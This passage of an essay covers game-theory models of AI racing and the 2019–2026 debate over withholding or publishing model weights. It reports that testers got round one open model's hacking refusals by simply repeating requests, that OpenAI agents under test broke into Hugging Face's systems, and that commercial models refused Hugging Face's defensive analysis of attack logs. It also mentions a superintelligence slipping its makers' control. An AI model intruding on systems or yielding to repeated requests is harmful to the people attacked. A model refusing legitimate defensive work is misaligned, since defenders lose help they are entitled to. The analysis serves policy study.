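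A team's payoff is its own progress minus that of its best rival. Given what the others are doing, it will therefore open its model if

δ ≥ the rise in its best rival's progress.

Suppose three teams have progress of 100, 95 and 70, and each would gain 3 by opening its model. If the last team opens its model, the leader learns little and gains only 1, so the last team is better off opening. If the leader opens its model, the second team gains 8 and catches up, so the leader stays closed. If the second team opens its model, the leader gains 4, more than the second team's own 3, so the second team stays closed too. In equilibrium, only the last team opens its model.

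Mladenovic and colleagues argue that teams well behind in the AI race have the most reason to publish. If teams can open part of a model, for example by releasing its weights but not its training data, at least one equilibrium always exists. If each team must release everything or nothing, there may be no equilibrium in which every team makes a definite choice.

The result casts doubt on whether laboratories would reach Gan's ideal case, in which they slow down because all of them publish everything at once. In this model, the leader would usually refuse to share its findings, so the others could still fall behind and race to catch up.

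Mladenovic and colleagues' model is less useful for judging whether openness is safe, because it has no disasters. They define the best outcome for society as the most total progress, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model faster progress can itself cause the harm. A team in Mladenovic and colleagues' model also ignores what its release does for anyone except its best rival. In the example, the last team could help a reckless fourth team go from 10 to 60 without any loss to itself.

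### Sharing the prize, and the Manhattan trap

A leader that will not share its model might still promise to share its profits. The windfall-clause model of Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added this promise to the 2013 race, where it lowers enmity. In that race the promise cannot help two level teams, since D/e is zero when the lead D is zero. It can help them when luck matters. In a level race with m at 5, lowering enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 raises each state's safety from 0.5 to 1 and cuts the chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero.

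Profit sharing would also help Fudenberg and Koh's two firms. If each gave the other a fifth of its profits, a firm that got ahead would keep only four fifths of its gain and would receive less from its rival. Its income would then grow with its own capability at a rate of 0.26 (0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.3) instead of 0.4, and racing would stop being an equilibrium at a yearly hazard of 19.5 percent instead of 30 percent. The lower limit would stay at 7.5 percent, because sharing does not change the firms' combined profits.

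Governments may care more about military power than profit. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman address them in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, are also reasons not to race. The case for a race assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman draw three conclusions from the same assumptions:

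- A rival that expects to lose all its power has good reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeds.
- A system strong enough to defeat a great power may also be too strong for its makers to control, especially if they are in a hurry.
- Whoever controls the system could overpower their own country's institutions, so a democracy might win the race and stop being one.

Some researchers describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint to winning but will race if it expects the other to. Szilard's attempt at a pact in 1939 had the same structure. With the payoffs in one example, a government should hold back only if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to do the same.

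This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence would be decisive but easily controlled, because it is hard to defend both beliefs with much confidence. But a government that holds both will value racing alone more highly. If it prefers that to joint restraint, it should race whatever it expects the other side to do, and trust no longer helps. The threat of attack also depends on the rival finding out in time. A government might therefore decide to race in secret, which would make an agreement harder to sustain and could provoke an attack if the rival found out.

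### Racing in an experiment

Most of these claims are about what rational players would do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Players could see their rival's choices, progress and accumulated risk.

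Unsafe development also had a higher immediate payoff. A player earned 2.4 for choosing it against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 0.6 to 1 for safe development. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine on average. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

A winner could still lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

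Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The findings about falling behind come from a later search through 2,888 decisions.

The clearest pattern was imitation. In a level race, players who had just chosen safe development had 80 to 90 percent higher odds of switching to unsafe development if their opponent had just chosen it. Falling behind had a weaker effect. When both players had last chosen safe development, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 percent in one analysis, but in another the effect was too uncertain to rule out chance. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, the estimate was reversed, with those further ahead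 taking more risk. The title therefore overstates the evidence, and Fernández Domingos and Han say that their analysis does not establish causes.

The rules also gave followers a good reason to take risks. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a follower's unsafe choices carried no risk unless the follower caught up. A tiny lead was enough to win, so in a nine-round game against someone who always played safe, one unsafe choice won the whole prize with at most a 10 percent risk of losing it. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect publicity to be dangerous in this kind of decisive race, but the experiment could not test that because every pair could see everything.

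A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), has language models play the same game and extends it to more than two companies. According to its title, the models adopted more extreme policies than people did, which is a reason not to substitute them for human players.

### Why the models disagree

These models recommend different policies mainly because they make different assumptions about four things.

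| Model | What players see | Can they respond to each other? | Who suffers from a disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Nothing, their own capability, or both | No | Both states |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Everything, at once or after a lag | Yes, at any time | Both firms |
| Gan | The rules of the race, but no news during it | No | All laboratories |
| Mladenovic and colleagues | Everything | No | There are no disasters |
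| Fernández Domingos and Han | Everything | Yes, every round | Only a winner or tied player |

Being able to see a rival's progress has opposite effects depending on whether players can respond to what they see. A state that chooses its safety level only once can use the information only to judge whether cutting corners would help it win. A firm that can change its speed later can also use it to punish a rival for cheating, and the rival knows this before deciding whether to cheat. Outside evaluators are therefore most useful when companies have already agreed on a pace. Without an agreement, a report that two companies are equally advanced might just lead both to speed up.

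Who would suffer from a disaster matters as much. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can wait because a disaster would ruin the follower too, so the leader can believe that the follower will hold back once it has caught up. If the follower expected to escape the harm, or to lose everything by coming second anyway, it would not have this reason to stop. Private insurance or a government bailout could therefore weaken an agreement between companies, even if they could monitor each other perfectly.

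The fourth assumption is that followers never give up. In the patent-race models, a follower with running costs might quit after learning it was behind, which would give a careful leader time for safety work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pay nothing to develop their technology, so a follower always keeps going. This assumption is unrealistic for AI companies, which spend enormous sums on computers and could run out of money or investors. It fits governments better, since Stalin did not abandon the atomic bomb when he learned that the Americans had one.

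## 2019 to 2026: whom the withholding of AI models delays

A company that has built an AI model has to decide who may use it. It can keep the model on its own computers and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse and withdraw the model later. Or it can publish the weights, after which nobody can recall the copies. Some companies have tried options in between, releasing a model in stages or to selected users first.

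### From GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

In February 2019 OpenAI, whose founders had promised to make everything it developed available to everyone, announced a model called GPT-2 and published only a small version. The model wrote unusually fluent text. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) quotes the company's reason, "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the largest on 5 November. That was 264 days after the announcement, by the count of Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

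According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the intervals between GPT-2 releases gave OpenAI and its partners time to study the risks and benefits of each model size. Readers scored the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, so OpenAI thought releasing it would add little danger. One partner showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. However, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it hoped publishing the model would help people detect its output.

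OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model probably did not hold back many capable attackers. VentureBeat reported that by August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with five organisations that had replicated the model. Other developers released larger models before OpenAI released the full version in November. OpenAI finished the staged release anyway, as a test case for more powerful models.

A staged release also fails if the weights leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days later (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*).

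Other developers published their models' weights on the day they announced them. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with R1, a model trained to reason step by step. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer the year before that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage and that openness attracts talented people. OpenAI did the same in August 2025 with its gpt-oss models, which it presented as a way to widen access to AI and to spread American models. Before publishing them, it had tried adapting them for harmful purposes to see how dangerous they could become.

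In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot, released its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service and published the weights eleven days later, under the slogan "Open Frontier Intelligence". Few people can run the model themselves, because Moonshot recommends using at least 64 specialised AI chips.

Meanwhile, two American companies restricted models that were good at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, in a programme to secure critical software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before the model's public release (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, *The Oracle's Gambit*, 2026). In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it had rated a "critical" cyber risk under its own safety rules. The public version therefore refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would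 limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

### Who would get the capability anyway

The dispute over GPT-2 led Shevlane and Dafoe to ask, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends partly on what each side would have discovered without the publication. An attacker gains most in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the research but not to have done it himself. Defenders gain only if an adequate defence exists and they can put it in place.

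People who work in computer security often favour publishing software flaws, because the maker can then fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that publishing their own work would have the same benefit. For example, no software patch could have stopped readers from believing fluent false text.

Commey analyzes the question mathematically for a company deciding how to release a finished AI model. This differs from analyses of openness during development, when publishing also affects who wins the race. If the company withholds the model, a government agency or a large criminal group might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, train its own model on the withheld model's answers or use a foreign model. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software often has none of these options.

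Let s be the adversaries' hazard rate of finding an adequate substitute for a withheld model, and d the defenders' rate. The group with the higher rate finds a substitute sooner on average, so withholding the model gives adversaries more expected time with the capability than it gives defenders exactly when s is greater than d. This holds even if later years count for less.

In Commey's starting case, which he chose for illustration, s is 0.95 a year and d is 0.70. Adversaries wait a little over a year on average, and defenders nearly a year and a half. With these rates, the chances after one year are:

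| Group | Has the capability if the company withholds the model | Increase if the company publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced adversaries | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Almost none | Almost 100 points |

### Why faster adversaries do not settle the matter

Publishing the model in this example helps defenders more than well-resourced adversaries, but it most helps opportunistic attackers, who would not steal or build a model but would misuse one they could download. Withholding the model delays these attackers almost completely, and can therefore be the better policy if there are enough of them, even though it favours the best-equipped adversaries over defenders.

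A capability can also be more useful for attack than for defence. In Commey's example, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (s is 2 and d is 0.5), but the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders. After a year, publication has added 0.68 units of capability to the adversaries and 0.61 to the defenders.

The last difficulty is that publication is permanent. Suppose a hostile state already has an equally good model, so withholding this one does nothing to stop it. Suppose also that publishing would let defenders prevent 3 units of harm a year and opportunistic attackers do 1 unit more, for a net gain of 2 a year. If never being able to recall the model is a one-time loss of 4 units, then at Commey's discount rate of 35 percent it equals a loss of 1.4 a year, and publishing is worthwhile. If opportunistic attackers did 2 units of harm instead of 1,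 publishing would not be worthwhile, because the net gain would fall to 1 a year.

### A head start for defenders

Under a defender-first window, a company gives a model to selected defenders for a limited time and then publishes it. This gives the defenders a deadline, whereas the tiered access that biologists set up for redesigned proteins has no fixed end. The head start is useful only if the defenders put protection in place before the window closes and adversaries find a substitute for the model, whichever comes first.

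If defenders deploy protection at rate m, adversaries find substitutes at rate s and the window lasts t years, Commey's formula for the probability of success is

m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t)).

The first factor is the chance that the defenders would beat the adversaries if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose defenders need two years on average (m = 0.5), adversaries need three months (s = 4) and the window lasts one year. The first factor is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the second is 0.989, so the window has about a 0.11 probability of succeeding. Even an endless window would succeed only one time in nine. A company could truthfully say it had given defenders a whole year, even though they would very likely have got no protection before their adversaries caught up.

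The formula describes a single typical deployment. Protecting a browser doesn't protect a hospital's old scheduling software, so the value of a window also depends on which defenders the company chooses.

### Four policies, and what their shares mean

Commey scores four policies by their benefits minus the harm from attacks and the lasting loss from irreversible release. He calculates the best policy for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, such as the adversaries' speed and the amount of opportunistic misuse.

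| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders a head start, then publish with safeguards | 31.3% |
| Keep control of access | 18.3% |
| Publish the weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

The first row shows that publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of combinations. That would be the probability that it is right only if every combination were equally likely in the real world, and Commey chose the ranges himself to illustrate the possibilities. When he widened them, safeguarded publication was best in 33.4 percent of combinations and controlled access in 32.3 percent. When he narrowed them, controlled access was best in only 7.7 percent.

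The result depends more on opportunistic misuse than on the adversaries' speed. Controlled access is best in 2.5 percent of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 percent when it is in the highest. Going from the slowest quarter of adversary speeds to the fastest lowers that share from 25.3 to 12.9 percent. Someone deciding whether to publish a model should therefore worry at least as much about how many new attackers it would create as about how soon a rival government would catch up.

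The success of safeguarded publication also depends on how much misuse the safeguards deter. Commey accepts that experts can remove safeguards from published weights, but he assumes that they still deter between 30 and 85 percent of opportunistic misuse, which looks generous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open models for its report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but the testers got round this by repeating the request a few times. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing, according to the news site The Decoder.

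Asking a model again takes no skill, so if these models are typical, companies that publish weights "with safeguards" are in practice following something close to the fourth policy in the table, which did worst. Better safeguards could change this, but a company would have to show that they deter ordinary users before claiming the benefit.

### Why better models for everyone may not help defenders

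Commey focuses mainly on when each side gets a capability. Landolt and colleagues model what happens afterwards, in a game where a laboratory decides how many weeks to reserve a new model for defenders. A defender and an adversary then work on the same flaws in widely used software. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. It then takes nine weeks for everyone to install the patch. The adversary only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The adversary can also study a released patch to work out what it fixes.

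Each step has a certain chance of success per week, depending on the AI model. For example, a player with Mythos Preview has a 31 percent chance of finding a flaw each week, so it needs 1/0.31, or 3.2 weeks, on average. Adding up the steps gives a rough idea of who finishes first:

| Models | Adversary has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o, from 2024 | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
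| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, adversary has its predecessor, Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender becomes much faster but loses its lead over the attacker. In the full game, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare hardly changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, its welfare rises to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders gain from having a better model than attackers, and gain little when both sides get better models.

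They estimate that the best window for a model like Mythos Preview is 24 weeks if there are two flaws to fix and 12 weeks if there is one. They stress that these lengths are approximate. They could not measure what delay costs a laboratory, so they chose a value from the range where an intermediate window is best.

They did not measure the weekly chances of success either, but had the language model GPT-5.1 estimate them from published test results in the roles of five security experts. A head start was the best policy in 80 to 95 percent of simulations that varied these estimates. The result therefore holds despite the disagreements among the five imaginary experts, but all five are the same model using the same evidence. If GPT-5.1 is wrong about how test scores translate into real attacks, all five estimates will probably be wrong in the same way.

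The game also leaves out the danger that Commey emphasises, because it assumes that the adversary has only the older model until the laboratory publishes the new one. In Commey's terms, this sets s to zero. If adversaries could download an equally good model after four months, defenders would have no advantage for almost seven weeks at the end of a 24-week window.

### How far behind the open models are

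A realistic estimate of the gap in general ability between the best open and closed models is four months. The research institute Epoch AI puts the average gap at about that, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, is 4.4 months.

AISI's July 2026 report estimated that open models lagged four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. In AISI's earlier internal tests, open models released from January to September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

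*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a closed model first reached the same score, so the lag grows until a better open model comes out. In its most recent figures, from 3 December 2026, Moonshot's newest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and Amazon's new Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind at its release, according to *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, HeadTopics' Japanese summary of Raschka's analysis.

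A single number also cannot show the large differences between skills. British and American government testers found the earlier Kimi K3 to be the best open model so far at attacking software, but far behind the leading American models, The Decoder reports. AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match the large jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

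The lag is even weaker evidence of how followers catch up. They may read published research, do their own, steal weights or use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Suppose two followers are each four months behind the leader. One works independently, and the other relies on distillation and would be twelve months behind without it. If the leader stopped selling access to its model, only the second would be delayed, by eight months. The four-month lag alone is not enough to tell which follower relies on distillation.

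The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than at other things. That would make sense if Moonshot could copy only what American companies allowed the public to use. If so, restricting Mythos Preview would have kept that model's best skills out of reach. But Kimi K3's weakness could also come from having less computing power or less time, since Mythos Preview appeared only three months before Kimi K3.

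If adversaries would take four months on average to catch up even with the model withheld, s is 3 a year in the formula for a head start. Suppose defenders need nine weeks on average to deploy protection. A three-month window then succeeds 59 percent of the time. Extending the window to a year raises the success rate only to 66 percent, because adversaries will usually have caught up by then. Keeping the window at three months but halving the time defenders need raises the rate from 59 to 77 percent. A company that wants to help defenders might therefore do more by paying people to write and install patches than by withholding the model for longer.

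### The dispute over open weights

By the summer of 2026, American politicians were arguing about whether to ban open weights. According to Mozilla, which supports open models and has long made open software, they decided against a ban.

Mozilla's case is largely about who controls AI. A company with the only copy of a model can raise its price, refuse customers or withdraw it. Open weights let people keep a model that suits them. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with too few speakers to interest a large company. It also recalls that open software helped to stop one company's attempt to control how people reached the web. AISI agrees that open models have benefits, including privacy and safety research that needs access to the weights.

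This is a good argument against depending on a single supplier, but a less convincing answer to the concentration of power over the most advanced AI. The best open models still come from a few companies, and Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full recipe for the training data. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can keep it for good, but will depend on Moonshot for its successor. A few months' lead could also be enough for the leading company if the newest model gives a decisive advantage.

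People who oppose releasing the most capable models point out that a mistaken release cannot be undone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that open weights favour attackers because the weights have less protection and nobody can recall them. A company that finds criminals using its hosted model can ban them and improve its safeguards, but it can do neither with a copy on someone else's computer.

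Open models also make attacks cheaper to attempt. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with a closed model. V4-Pro did not get as far in the attack, so this comparison somewhat overstates its advantage.

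An incident in July 2026 gave supporters of open weights their best example so far. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents. According to Commey, the commercial models it tried refused because the records were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the records private.

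The incident shows that restrictions meant for attackers can stop defenders when they most need a model. It doesn't show that everyone should have the weights, because Hugging Face could have used a private copy supplied in advance by a developer, or a hosted model with an emergency setting for approved users. Commey recommends preparing options like these. The incident also shows that withholding a model from the public does not protect anyone from what its developer does with it, since the main intruder was an internal OpenAI model that the public could not download.

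Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts that nobody has measured. Commey points out that we don't know how long adversaries or defenders take to find substitutes, how often access to a model leads to working protection, or how many attackers would appear only if a model were free to download. The last matters most in his results and is probably the hardest to estimate before a release.

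### What developers gain from secrecy or release

A company may have a sincere safety reason for a policy that also makes it money. Selling access to a hosted model brings in subscription revenue and data, and makes customers dependent on the company, whether or not it protects anyone. Publishing the weights can undercut a competitor's product or establish a technical standard, while other people suffer most of the harm from misuse.

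Suppose a company would earn $10 million more by publishing a model than by selling access, but publication would do $40 million of harm to others. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, it counts $4 million and publishes. Now suppose selling access would earn $10 million more, and publication would prevent $40 million of harm by helping defenders. If the company again counts only a tenth of that benefit, it sells access. It makes the worse choice overall in both cases, so Commey is right that a company's preference is a poor guide to what is best for everyone.

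The companies that favour openness usually stand to gain from it. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that developers could run its open Llama 3.1 model for about half the cost of GPT-4o, and acknowledged that Meta would benefit if many people built on Llama. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, says that companies should open the most advanced abilities to as many people as possible. But his company is behind the leaders and so has less to lose by publishing, as Mladenovic and colleagues' model predicts.

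Amazon released Ergo in December 2026, and Nvidia plans to expand its own family of open models. Amazon rents out computers and Nvidia makes the chips inside them, so both can profit when people run a model that is free to download. An analyst quoted in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* thinks open models may bring such companies business, but she is unsure how much lasting revenue they will bring.

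Outsiders can check some of these claims without judging anyone's motives. Commey suggests tying a defender-first window to specific results, such as tested patches and a list of the software they protect. If a company limits a model to its partners for six months and can then show little protection, the partners had early access to a valuable product and the public got almost nothing for the delay.
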